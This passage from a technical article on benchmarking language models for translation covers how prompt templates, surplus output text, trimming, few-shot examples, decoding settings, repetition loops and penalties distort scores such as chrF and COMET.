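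The colon at the end of T3 and T4 sometimes led Mistral and Llama to continue with a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD. T4 still gave Llama its best zero-shot French score, so the colon harmed Llama less than the wording of T5, the template the team went on to use. In a zero-shot comparison with T5, Llama would have scored 39 points below Mistral.

Five examples in the prompt removed most of this effect. In French, the order was then Mistral, BLOOM, Llama under all six templates, and each model's scores under T1, T2, T5 and T6 differed by less than half a point. The colon still lowered Llama's score by about 4 points. In German, Mistral led Llama by 2.2 points with T1 and 5.2 with T3, so a bad template can still distort the gap between models without changing their order. For Swahili and Wolof, scores were mostly below 3 BLEU with or without examples, too low to compare templates.

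T3 puts a language name and a colon before each sentence, a layout that is very common in translation tests. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that the layout works for base models because bilingual text on the web often looks like this, so a model learns to connect it with translation without any training for the task.

### Newer models and the text they add

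Instruction-tuned models usually translate when asked to, but they can add surplus text, such as a preface, an explanation or a second version of the translation. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) found verbose output in several systems at WMT 2024, the yearly machine translation competition, with refusals to translate the most common form. Automatic metrics penalise even surplus text that would help a person, such as a note that a phrase has two readings.

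Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, tested five zero-shot prompts on four small instruction-tuned models and two commercial ones. They used 500 segments in each of three language pairs. One prompt was the bare layout of T3. The others were:

- the same layout after the request "Translate this from" one language to the other
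- a plain request followed by the text
- a request that also forbade explanations
- a form with the headings "Instruction", "Input" and "Response"

The plain request worked best for EuroLLM 9B and Qwen2.5 7B but made Gemini 2.0 Flash answer in the wrong language more often. The form with headings suited OpenAI's model, while the other models tended to copy parts of it into their output. The team read the lowest-scoring outputs and found that the low scores came mainly from redundant text around a translation that had hardly changed. The choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic spelling mistakes in it.

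In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 12 open models on 3,000 sentences in each of 22 language pairs, zero-shot and at temperature 1. Their three prompts were the bare T3 layout, a request to translate, and the same request with "and only output the target text" added. For the four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the table gives the percentage of outputs that contained explanatory text or were in the wrong language.

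| Model | Bare layout | Request | Request, "only output" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 40.6 | 69.5 | 7.1 |
| T5Gemma XL | 46.3 | 27.6 | 17.4 |

Turning the bare layout into a request made Llama much wordier and T5Gemma less so. The larger Gemma 3 27B added text or used the wrong language in more than 97% of outputs with both prompts, but in 3.2% when the prompt asked for only the translation. All three prompts are reasonable, but a tester who compared them using only Qwen3 models would see almost no difference.

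The low rates are probably overestimates. None of the 12 models got below 3.19% with any prompt, which suggests that the detector flags some clean translations. It searches for phrases such as "you can" and "please", which may appear in correct translations into English, the target language in six of the 22 pairs. Qwen3-4B's true rate could be close to zero. These false positives can't explain rates of 40% or 70%, however, and the detector agreed with the labels on 98% of 1,100 real noisy outputs that the team had collected partly by using the detector.

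### What surplus text costs in chrF

Suppose a model translates a sentence perfectly but puts a preface of the same length in front. Every character sequence of the reference appears in the output, so recall is 1. Only half of the output matches, so precision is 0.5. With b = 2:

chrF = (5 × 0.5 × 1) / (4 × 0.5 + 1) = 2.5 / 3 = 0.83

Now suppose the translation has 120 characters and the model then repeats a phrase until the output reaches 4,000. Precision is 120 / 4,000 = 0.03, and recall is still 1:

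chrF = (5 × 0.03 × 1) / (4 × 0.03 + 1) = 0.15 / 1.12 = 0.13

Repeating the correct translation would be no better, because chrF counts a sequence at most as often as the reference contains it. (The next section deals with the causes of such loops.)

Both results are cases of a simpler formula. If a clean translation has precision and recall x, and surplus text makes the output k times as long without adding any matches, then

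chrF = 5x / (4 + k)

The score halves only when the output is six times as long as the translation. The loss is also proportional to the score. A preface as long as the translation lowers any score by a sixth, which is 10 points at 60, as in the first section's example, but only 2 at 12. So if every model adds the same amount of text, the gaps between their scores shrink but their order stays the same.

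The ranking of models can change when only some of them add text. If Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B would both score 50 chrF on their translations alone, and each explanation is twice as long as the translation (k = 3), an affected output scores 36. Qian and Scherrer found explanatory text in 29% of Llama's outputs with the bare layout, 68% with the request and 3% with "only output", and in 3% of Qwen's outputs with each prompt. Under these assumptions, Llama would trail Qwen by about 4 points with the bare layout, 9 with the request and 0 with "only output". A 9-point gap is larger than most differences presented as progress in model reports.

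How chrF is averaged matters much more for loops than for prefaces. Suppose a model would otherwise score 50 on 1,000 sentences of equal length, but ten of its outputs end in a loop like the one above. If the software averages sentence scores, the model gets 49.6. If it pools the counts over the whole test, the ten long outputs make the total output 1.32 times as long, and the model gets 47.0. Reports often omit the averaging method.

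### Removing the surplus

Testers usually remove or prevent surplus text by cutting the output at a line break or a known pattern, telling the model to write only the translation, or asking for the translation between tags, as Marmonier and colleagues did. The last two depend on the model following the instruction, so cutting became standard for base models.

In *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model*, Bawden and Yvon (2023) tested the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, a larger version of the 7B model above. The larger model often kept generating text after its translation, so they deleted everything after the first line break or after a pattern that marks the start of a new translation. With one example in the prompt, French-to-English BLEU on a set of dialogues rose from 12.05 to 41.36. Zero-shot Hindi-to-English BLEU on FLORES rose from 3.40 to 30.19,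 so without this step the model would have seemed hardly able to translate Hindi.

Instructions work well on newer models. In *Prompting LLMs*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025) counted how many outputs contained a line break when the prompt had five examples, with and without the instruction "output translation only". The models translated 200 sentences into German, French and Spanish, each with ten different sets of examples. These are the percentages for the four small models, as ranges over the three languages.

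| Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0–2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 1–3 |
| Mistral 7B | 9–19 | 1–3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0 | 0 |

Three added words made almost no difference to Qwen2 but changed every output of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The team kept the instruction and also cut outputs at the line break. Using both is sensible because the cut handles the few outputs where the instruction fails.

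Cutting the output at the first line break fails when the translation isn't on the first line. In one example from Javorský and colleagues, Llama 3 8B begins "Based on the provided examples, here is a possible translation:", leaves a blank line, and only then gives the Spanish sentence. A harness that cuts there discards the translation and scores the English preface against the Spanish reference, for a chrF near zero. Without the cut, even an output three times as long as the translation would keep 71% of the translation's score. Cutting at the first line break also drops everything after the first paragraph when the source text has several.

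Cutting surplus text can also remove a correction. Qwen2 72B translated "Not surprisingly, this destruction also endangers bonobo survival" into German using a word that means "surprisingly", then corrected the mistake in what it called "a more accurate translation". After the cut, only the wrong version remains, so the score would measure the model's first attempt. This is arguably fair, since a user who wanted a single translation would have received the wrong one first.

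More elaborate extraction is still unreliable. Qian and Scherrer tested two approaches on 9,900 outputs with known clean translations. The first splits the output at line breaks, uses a quality-estimation model to pick the piece that best matches the source, and removes leftover labels with fixed rules. It recovered the exact translation in only 16% of the real noisy outputs. The second asks a large language model to extract the translation, and the better of the two models tested succeeded in 52%. Exact match is a harsh criterion, and language models supplied many of the reference answers. A more serious problem is that one of these models, Aya Expanse 32B, reworded about 40% of translations that were already clean, so a tester who used it would partly be scoring Aya's writing. All of these methods were much better at detecting surplus text than at removing it, so a harness can at least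 report how many outputs it flagged.

Whether output needs trimming depends on the task as well as the model, so testers can't check each model once and reuse the result. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) describes models that correct errors in scanned text, where, as in translation, the output should contain only the requested text. Llama models appeared to make the text much worse until the team removed their explanations, after which all of them improved it. Trimming hardly changed the Gemma models' results because they added almost no extra text, whereas Gemma 2 had added text to every translation in the test above.

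### Translations into the wrong language

Trimming cannot fix an output in the wrong language. Bawden and Yvon trimmed BLOOM's zero-shot translations from English into Hindi and still found that 20% were in another language, nearly always English. Adding one example to the prompt reduced this to 3%. Qian and Scherrer tested small models with the bare layout and found that the share was 1.8% for Qwen3-4B Instruct and 21.7% for Llama 3.2 3B. Asking for the target text only reduced the Llama share to 4.0%.

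These failures are more common in low-resource languages. In an example from Zebaze and colleagues, Mixtral 8x7B was asked for a Wolof translation but wrote a good French one. *FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025), a test of Philippine languages, shows a 70B model specialised for Southeast Asia translating "Tom winked at Mary" as "Tom mutiara kepada Mary", which is not Filipino.

The penalty for translating into the wrong language depends on the metric. chrF gives credit only for letter sequences that the two languages share, so French in place of Wolof scores low but seldom zero. COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, can give a wrong-language translation a high score. Schmidtová and colleagues warn about Russian output where the prompt asked for Ukrainian. To avoid this problem, Zebaze and colleagues use a variant, laCOMET, that sets the score to 0 if the output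 is empty or a language identifier finds the wrong language. If one model writes French instead of Wolof and another writes bad Wolof, COMET may rank the first higher, but laCOMET won't.

### Zero, one, five or ten examples

Examples show a model both the task and the format, so they should reduce surplus text. *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (Bhaskar and Krishnamurthy, 2024) reports the clearest drop. In translation from English into Assamese, Khasi, Mizo and Manipuri, 66% of zero-shot outputs had unnecessary text around the translation, compared with 0.18% of outputs when the prompt included ten examples.

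The scores rose much less. These are the chrF values for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they ran with different numbers of examples.

| Examples | Assamese | Khasi | Mizo | Manipuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 13.7 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |

The gains are between 1 and 4 points, and the model still wasn't good at Khasi even with cleaner output. The formula above explains why the gains are small. If the surplus text was about as long as the translation, 66% of outputs lost a sixth of an already low score, which is only about 2 points. The paper doesn't state whether the team trimmed outputs before scoring. If the team did, the gains come from better translations.

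These figures seem to conflict with those of Javorský and colleagues, whose Llama 3 8B added text to every output despite five examples. The two teams used different model versions, prompts and languages, and one counted wrapped translations while the other counted line breaks. Examples alone evidently don't reliably stop chat models from adding text, but a prompt can easily combine them with an instruction not to. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026), for instance, follows its examples with a request for the translation without "extra commentary, formatting, or chattiness".

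The number of examples can also change which model leads. In the main experiments of Zebaze and colleagues, BLOOM 7B1 trailed Llama 2 7B by 8.3 laCOMET points in French with one random example (77.3 to 85.6) and led it by 0.6 with five (86.5 to 85.9). Going from five examples to ten changed neither model's score by more than 0.1 points. One random example is therefore too few for a well-resourced language, but five look like enough.

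For Swahili and Wolof, the choice of examples matters more than the number. Replacing random examples with sentences similar to the one being translated raised five-shot COMET scores in Wolof by 11.8 points for Mistral, 11.2 for Llama 2, 8.2 for Gemma 7B and 5.3 for BLOOM. BLOOM's lead over Mistral shrank from 11.9 points to 5.4. COMET's encoder doesn't cover Wolof, so the exact values are not very reliable, but part of the gain came from more outputs being in the right language, which a language identifier can check.

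Adding examples can also make translations worse. *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested translation of FLORES into five low-resource languages, with the same four human-made examples in every prompt. In Khmer, the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 62.0 to 65.0 COMET and lowered Llama 3.1 70B from 72.7 to 51.1, so the small model went from 10.7 points behind to 13.9 ahead. The 70B model still answered in Khmer, but its average output grew from 242 to 439 tokens, and some outputs repeated the same strings. Ten other sets of examples gave the same drop, so an unlucky choice of examples doesn't explain it. Long prompts can also fill a model's context window. OLMo 7B, which reads at most 2,048 tokens, returned mostly empty outputs with 20 examples in tests by Zebaze and colleagues.

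### Comparing base and instruction-tuned models

A base model needs examples in its prompt, while an instruction-tuned model is trained to respond to requests in its chat template. A comparison of both kinds must either use the same prompt, which favours one of them, or give them different prompts.

Zero-shot chat prompts match what users do and don't require example translations in the target language. They suit instruction-tuned models, provided the prompt asks for the translation only. For a base model, a zero-shot score mostly measures whether the model recognised the task. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 5.3 BLEU in French with a zero-shot prompt and 45.2 when the same prompt included five examples.

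A few-shot completion prompt, which is plain text with solved translations and no chat markers, gives a base model a fair chance and makes the choice of template nearly irrelevant. It puts instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, because the format differs from their training and they may still add explanations. This disadvantage is probably smaller than the one base models face with other prompts, because a stop at the line break and a "translation only" instruction remove most of the surplus text, whereas the harness cannot recover a translation when a base model has written a date instead.

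Some studies give each kind of model its own prompt format. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) uses TowerInstruct's training prompt for that model and a plain-language equivalent for its base version and Llama 2, all zero-shot. This is a fair way to study how each model behaves, but a weaker way to measure what instruction tuning added, because the measured difference includes the base version's disadvantage without examples.

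For a ranking that mixes base and instruction-tuned models, the best default is to give every model the same five examples in the target language and stop its output at a line break. If the ranking covers only instruction-tuned models, the tester can put the examples into the chat template as earlier exchanges, as Tu and colleagues did for their multiple-choice tests, or drop them and use a zero-shot request with the "only" clause. In both cases, scoring the outputs before and after trimming takes little extra work. If model A leads only before trimming, its advantage is that it stops when it has finished. That matters if the output will go straight into other software, but much less if the goal is to find out which model translates Khmer better.

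## Greedy decoding and the settings Qwen3's developers recommend

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Many teams use greedy decoding because a second run should give the same output. But Alibaba's Qwen team warns against using it in one of the two modes of its Qwen3 models. A comparison that uses greedy decoding for every model may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

### What a random draw costs

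Suppose a model answers a four-option question with a single letter, and assigns a probability of 0.50 to B, the correct answer, 0.25 to C, 0.15 to A and 0.10 to D. With greedy decoding, the model always answers B and gets the point. With a single sample at temperature 1, it answers B only half the time.

Two other settings limit which tokens the software can draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. The table shows the percentage chance that the software writes each letter if it applies the temperature before top-p. The two middle rows use the values Qwen recommends for Qwen3.

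| Setting | B (correct) | C | A | D | Accuracy over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 | 73 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 43.2 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 69 | 22 | 9 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Temperature 1, no top-p | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 34.5 |

The last column assumes a well-calibrated model, whose 0.50 option is right on half of such questions, its 0.25 option on a quarter, and so on. Sampling gains a few points when the most probable letter is wrong but loses more when that letter is right.

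Sampling lowers accuracy less when a model gives its top answer a higher probability. If the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, one draw at temperature 1 lowers a calibrated model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, a loss of 9 points instead of 16. Small models seldom give one answer such a high probability in languages they have learned poorly.

Sampling also favors overconfident models. A hypothetical model that always gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.95 but is right on only 45% of questions would score 43.7% with one draw per question at temperature 1. That moves it from 5 points behind the calibrated model in the table under greedy decoding to 9 points ahead. Among real models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B was clearly overconfident in the letter-scoring tests.

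Sampling also adds noise. If the right letter had a probability of 0.5 on each of the 400 questions in Global MMLU Lite, scores would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Averaging five runs would reduce this to 1.1 points, but it wouldn't correct the average drop in score that sampling causes.

Few studies have directly measured how much accuracy is lost by sampling. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) had models choose the moral of an English fable from five options, and on 100 of the fables they compared one answer sampled at temperature 1 with the most probable letter. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% with the sampled answer and 71.0% with the most probable letter, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. These differences are no larger than the spread between the three runs, so sampling had almost no effect on either model's accuracy. Both models are large,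 though, and probably put most of their probability on one letter. The result is therefore weak evidence about a 3B model answering in Khmer, where the arithmetic above predicts a much larger loss.

### Which advice applies to which mode

By default, a Qwen3 model runs in thinking mode, writing out its reasoning before it answers. In non-thinking mode, it answers directly. The model card, the description that developers publish with a model, gives separate settings for the two modes. In the Qwen3-8B card, Qwen writes "DO NOT use greedy decoding" for thinking mode, citing lower performance and endless repetitions. Qwen gives no such warning for non-thinking mode and only suggests sampling with slightly different values.

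The model cards for two small successors, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, omit the warning but recommend sampling in both modes. These are the values for general text tasks.

| Model and mode | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking (default) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | optional, 0 to 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | optional, 0 to 2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking (default) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | 1.5 |
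| Qwen3.5-4B, non-thinking | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, thinking | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, non-thinking (default) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 2.0 |

So "Qwen's recommended settings" is ambiguous unless the model and mode are named. With the same probabilities on the four-option question above, the non-thinking settings for Qwen3.5-4B would produce the right letter 73% of the time, and those for Qwen3.5-2B would do so 50% of the time.

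All three cards include the warning that a higher presence penalty reduces endless repetition but may occasionally cause language mixing and a slight drop in performance. Qwen doesn't explain the mixing, but the cause may be how the penalty shifts probability between tokens. Subtracting 2 from a token's logit divides its odds by about 7.4. If a sentence needs a common word a second time and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, the penalty lowers it to 0.55. The rest goes to tokens the model hasn't used yet, which can include the same word in another language. Translations are more exposed to this than one-letter answers. In vLLM, widely used software for running language models, the presence penalty counts only tokens the model has already generated, so it can't affect the first token.

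The advice also varies between model versions and their quantized copies. For a quantized Qwen3-8B, a smaller file that stores the model's numbers less precisely, Qwen recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 in both modes. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, it recommends no presence penalty in thinking mode and 1.5 in non-thinking mode. The Qwen3.5-4B card has two different lists of settings for reasoning tasks in non-thinking mode. One gives top-p 0.95, top-k 20 and a presence penalty of 1.5, and the other gives top-p 1.0, top-k 40 and a presence penalty of 2.0. A user pointed out the same contradiction in the card of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and later found that the two lists matched.

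Qwen doesn't always follow its own advice when it benchmarks its models. In a note on the language tests in the Qwen3.5-2B card, Qwen reports a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and a presence penalty of 1.5. These are the thinking-mode values, but the same table also includes non-thinking scores and scores for the older Qwen3-1.7B. If the note applies to the whole table, Qwen used the newest model's settings for every score.

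The choice between thinking and non-thinking mode can matter more than any sampling value. On IFEval, an English test of whether replies obey checkable instructions, Qwen3.5-2B trails Qwen3-1.7B by 7.0 points in non-thinking mode (61.2 to 68.2) but leads by 6.1 in thinking mode (78.6 to 72.5). On a multilingual version of MMLU, Qwen3.5-2B leads by 10.2 points in non-thinking mode and by 6.1 in thinking mode.

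### Why loops start and why sampling doesn't always end them

Qwen3's developers warn about endless repetitions, or repetition loops, in which the output repeats a word or phrase until it reaches the length limit. Language models learn from text in which names, refrains and list items recur, so a phrase that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again. After a few repetitions it can be by far the most probable continuation. Greedy decoding then keeps repeating it, because it always picks the most probable token.

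With sampling, the model can leave a loop at any step, but how likely it is to do so depends on the token probabilities. Suppose the next token of the loop always has a probability of 0.98. At temperature 1 without top-p, the chance that the model is still looping is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, after 50 tokens and practically zero after 500. If the probability is 0.999 instead, the chance that it is still looping after 500 tokens is 61%.

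Top-p can prevent the model from leaving a loop. With top-p 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.98 exceeds the limit alone, so the software discards every other token and each draw gives the same result as greedy decoding. This is probably one reason for the presence penalty in the Qwen3.5 settings. Subtracting 1.5 from the logits of the loop's tokens lowers 0.98 to 0.92, which is below the limit and lets other tokens back in. But it lowers 0.999 only to 0.996, and a presence penalty doesn't grow when a token appears again, so a strong loop can continue even with the recommended settings.

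Qwen acknowledges in the Qwen3.5-2B model card that, even with the recommended settings, the model is more prone to thinking loops than other Qwen3.5 models. Qwen advises users to tune the settings for their own task and to watch the output as it arrives so they can interrupt a loop.

Loops are more likely in languages that a model has learned poorly. A model trained on little Sesotho text probably gives low probabilities to good continuations of a Sesotho sentence, so a copy of something already in the text can get a higher probability. The model may also predict poorly where a sentence should end.

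A deployment linked to the United Nations had this problem with TranslateGemma, a Google translation model. The software allowed up to 4,096 tokens of output and used no repetition penalty, and the model repeated the phrase "e mahere" hundreds of times in a Sesotho translation. Forden's *Fix TranslateGemma repetition loop* describes adding a repetition penalty of 1.2 and lowering the output limit to 2,048 tokens, which is still ample because the source texts are typically shorter than 500 tokens.

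The penalty can stop a loop from forming, while the limit only shortens it. The developers introduced both at once and published no translation scores, so it's unclear how much either one helped, or whether the penalty made other translations worse. The case still shows that loops occur in models built for translation, and that a default limit can let them run for thousands of tokens.

*Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence, from mathematics. The team tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 250 math word problems in each of 17 African languages, including Sesotho, with the models reasoning in the language of the question. Earlier work cited in the paper found that repetition is a common failure in low-resource languages. The team used English hints to train the models to reason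 better in the African languages. For Qwen3-1.7B, this training reduced repetition and raised the average score from 9.1% to 15.5%.

The two changes occurred together, which fits the idea that loops come from weak command of a language but doesn't prove that the loops caused the wrong answers. They could have, because the model had to put its answer in a box, and a loop can use up the token limit before the model does so. During training, the share of outputs with a boxed answer rose and fell with the score, with average correlations of 0.63 to 0.84 across the three model sizes. All the tests used sampling at temperature 1 with top-p 0.95, so the repetition occurred without greedy decoding.

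### Measuring repetition

Liu and colleagues measure repetition with the n-gram repeat rate. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens or words, and the rate is the share of these sequences that are not new:

repeat rate = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (number of all n-grams)

If a model translates a sentence into 20 different words and then writes "e mahere" 200 times, the output has 420 words and 417 four-word sequences. Twenty distinct sequences begin in the translation, and the loop adds two more, "e mahere e mahere" and "mahere e mahere e". The repeat rate is therefore 1 − 22/417, or about 0.95, compared with 0 without the loop.

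Sequences of four or more words work better than single words, because common words recur in any normal text. Liu and colleagues computed the rate for several sequence lengths, and the models ranked in the same order at each length.

An average over a whole test can hide these loops. If 10 of 1,000 translations end in a loop like this one, the average rate is only about 0.01, but ten long loops can lower chrF by about 3 points when the software pools its counts. The share of outputs above a threshold such as 0.5 is more useful, along with the share that reached the length limit. A threshold that suits short translations may not suit long reasoning, which is more repetitive because the model restates the question and checks its work.

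The unit used to count repetition matters when models have different tokenizers. If one tokenizer splits Burmese or Amharic into many small pieces and another uses whole words, the first will give a higher count of repeated sequences, even for the same text. Counting words or characters avoids this. The problem doesn't arise in the study by Liu and colleagues because all their models are from the Qwen3 family.

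vLLM can also detect loops while the model is writing. The tester sets the longest pattern to look for and the number of repetitions that counts as a loop, and the software stops the output when it finds one. The feature is off by default. It saves time, but it also shortens the surplus text and so raises chrF, which means it has to be on for every model in a comparison or for none.

### Settings that come with the model

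A tester can use sampling or a repetition penalty without choosing to. Developers often publish a model with a file, generation_config.json, that can set the temperature, top-p, top-k or repetition penalty. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, applies these values unless the tester overrides them, and vLLM can do the same. Qwen states that the defaults in Qwen3-8B's file are the values for thinking mode. The example code in Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 sets only an output limit, so anyone who copies it gets the file's sampling values.

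The result of leaving everything unset therefore depends on the software.

| Software and model | Values that apply if the tester sets nothing |
|---|---|
| Transformers, Qwen3-8B | temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 |
| vLLM's own defaults, any model | temperature 1, no top-p or top-k limit, no penalties, 16 tokens of output |
| LM Studio, Qwen3.5-4B | temperature 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, presence penalty 1.5 |
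| Ollama, Qwen3 | context of 2,048 tokens, unlimited output |

LM Studio and Ollama are programs for running models on a personal computer, and the values for Qwen3.5-4B come from LM Studio's *qwen3.5 4b* page. Qwen warns that Ollama's defaults can cause trouble for Qwen3. When the context is full, Ollama drops the oldest tokens and keeps generating, so a loop never reaches a limit and Ollama eventually drops the question too. vLLM, by contrast, stops after 16 tokens by default, which would cut off almost any translation.

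Setting the temperature to 0 overrides only some of the file's settings. vLLM's published code treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding and resets top-p, top-k and min-p (which excludes tokens whose probability is too low relative to that of the most probable token) to values that have no effect. It leaves the repetition and presence penalties unchanged. vLLM then picks the most probable token after applying the penalties, which may not be the token that was most probable before them.

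Two models run with the same command and a temperature of 0 can still have different decoding settings if one model's settings file contains a repetition penalty, the other's doesn't, and the software reads those files. A paper that reports "greedy decoding" for both is then accurate but incomplete. To rule this out, the tester has to explicitly set the repetition penalty to 1 and the presence penalty to 0 for every model.

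### When two greedy runs disagree

A question on vLLM's forum, *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results*, looks like a case of this. A user gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the prompt "How are you?" in both programs, with sampling off or almost off. Both replies began "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings", but the vLLM reply continued ", but I'm" and the Transformers reply "or emotions like humans".

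A forum reply, apparently from an automated assistant, attributed the difference to small numerical differences and the order in which the software processes requests. These effects are real and can change a token when the two most probable candidates are almost tied. But the user's script turned off the repetition penalty only in vLLM. If Transformers took a penalty from the model's file, it would have lowered the probability of a comma, since the output already contained one after "model", and made "or" more likely, which is where the two outputs diverge. One example can't settle the matter, but turning off the penalty in Transformers too would be an easy test.

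The script also set the temperature to 0.00000001 instead of 0. vLLM's current code raises such tiny values to a fixed minimum, so it samples at a very low temperature rather than decoding greedily. The effect is small because the most probable token is still chosen almost every time, but only a temperature of exactly 0 guarantees greedy decoding.

Repeated runs of the same software can also give different scores. Marcuzzo and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever a model allowed it, to get deterministic results, and ran every model except two costly reasoning models three times on 709 fables. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.8 for Mistral 7B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. They reached all the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' servers, and they shuffled the answer options. If the shuffling differed between runs,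 it could explain some or all of the spread. Either way, run-to-run variation can account for part of a 2-point gap between two small models, even if the report describes the decoding as deterministic.

### Matched settings or each developer's own

The usual argument for matched settings is that without them, a higher score could come from either a better model or a better-tuned temperature. Matching also makes a comparison easier to repeat and prevents developers from gaining points by trying more settings than their rivals. Liu and colleagues used one configuration for all models and training methods to keep the comparison fair. This works well in their study because they mainly compare versions of the same Qwen3 models, which are likely to respond similarly to a given temperature.

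However, using the same temperature for every model can favour one of them, just as using the same prompt can. Liu and colleagues' configuration sets the temperature to 1.0 with no top-k limit, whereas Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen3's thinking mode. This difference probably matters little for measuring the effect of their training, but it would matter in a comparison with a different family of models whose developers recommend a temperature of 1.

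The length limit, which they also matched, changed the measured gaps between models too. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 12 sampled replies was correct. With 1,024 tokens per reply, the original Qwen3-8B solved 14.7% of the problems and Qwen3-1.7B solved 7.4%. With 4,096 tokens, they solved 19.4% and 9.1%, so the gap grew from 7.4 to 10.3 points. The gap between the 8B and 4B models shrank from 1.0 to 0.2 points, so a reader who saw only the results at the longer limit would conclude that the 8B model is hardly better than the 4B.

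Greedy decoding is a more serious case because running every model greedily in thinking mode would expose Qwen3 to the repetition its developers warn about, while a model that seldom loops would lose little. The ranking would partly measure how well each model works with greedy decoding. People who use Qwen3 with its default settings file would not see that behaviour, so the developers' settings give a better estimate of the results they would get.

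The developers' recommended settings have weaknesses too. Qwen's have changed between releases and have sometimes contradicted each other within a model card. They are meant for general use, so a presence penalty of 1.5 or 2 that suits a long chat may damage a translation by pushing the model towards words it hasn't used. If only some developers recommend settings, the other models run on the software's defaults.

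The best decoding setting depends on what the model has to write. When the reply is a single letter in non-thinking mode, greedy decoding is clearly better for all models. The reply is too short to loop, the presence penalty can't act on the first token, and sampling would only lower the scores and make them noisier. Log-probability scoring doesn't require a decoding setting.

The best settings for translation in non-thinking mode are less clear. Greedy decoding with all penalties explicitly off is a sensible default, and Qwen's warning doesn't cover this mode. But the tester should publish the share of looping outputs for each model and language, because the average score won't reveal that a model loops in 2% of its Sesotho translations and never in French. If one model loops much more than the others, a second run with the developers' settings would show how much of its deficit comes from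 decoding.

Evaluations in thinking mode should use the developers' settings, because greedy decoding is known to cause problems there, and should report the average and spread of several runs. The length limit should be high enough that few replies reach it. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen recommends 32,768 tokens for most tasks, eight times the 4,096-token maximum that Liu and colleagues set for the African word problems. A limit that cuts off only the models that reason at length would distort the ranking much as a loop does.

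## What a repetition penalty does when the answer must repeat its input

Testers often use a repetition penalty to stop loops, and some use one without knowing it because the model's settings file includes it. But it penalizes necessary repeats as well as loops. A translation has to repeat names and numbers from its source, and a corrected sentence repeats nearly all of the original. So the penalty can lower the score of a model that never loops, and it can hurt one model far more than another.

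### The rule

For a penalty r, the software changes the logit z of every token that already occurs in the prompt or the output:

z′ = z / r, if z is positive

z′ = z × r, if z is zero or negative

The penalty changes only the logits of tokens that have already occurred. Values of r above 1 make these tokens less likely, values below 1 make them more likely, and 1 has no effect. Transformers applies the penalty at most once per token, however often the token has occurred, according to *Utilities for Generation* in Hugging Face's documentation. By default, tokens in the prompt also count as having occurred if the model reads the prompt and writes the answer as one continuous text, as most current language models do.

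The other two common penalties work differently.

| Penalty | Tokens affected | Change to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | In the prompt or the output | Divides or multiplies by r |
| Presence | In the output | Subtracts a fixed amount |
| Frequency | In the output | Subtracts an amount for each occurrence |

In vLLM, a tester can set r to any value above 0, while the other two penalties must lie between −2 and 2.

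The repetition penalty comes from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. If a model correctly gives "Canberra" the highest probability as the capital of Australia, sampling may still pick "Sydney". Greedy decoding picks "Canberra" but tends to loop in longer texts. *CTRL* therefore combined greedy decoding with a penalty on tokens the model had already generated, and found that a value of about 1.2 worked well. It also noted that the method works only if the model has learned reliable enough probabilities, which is a demanding condition for a small model writing Khmer or Hausa.

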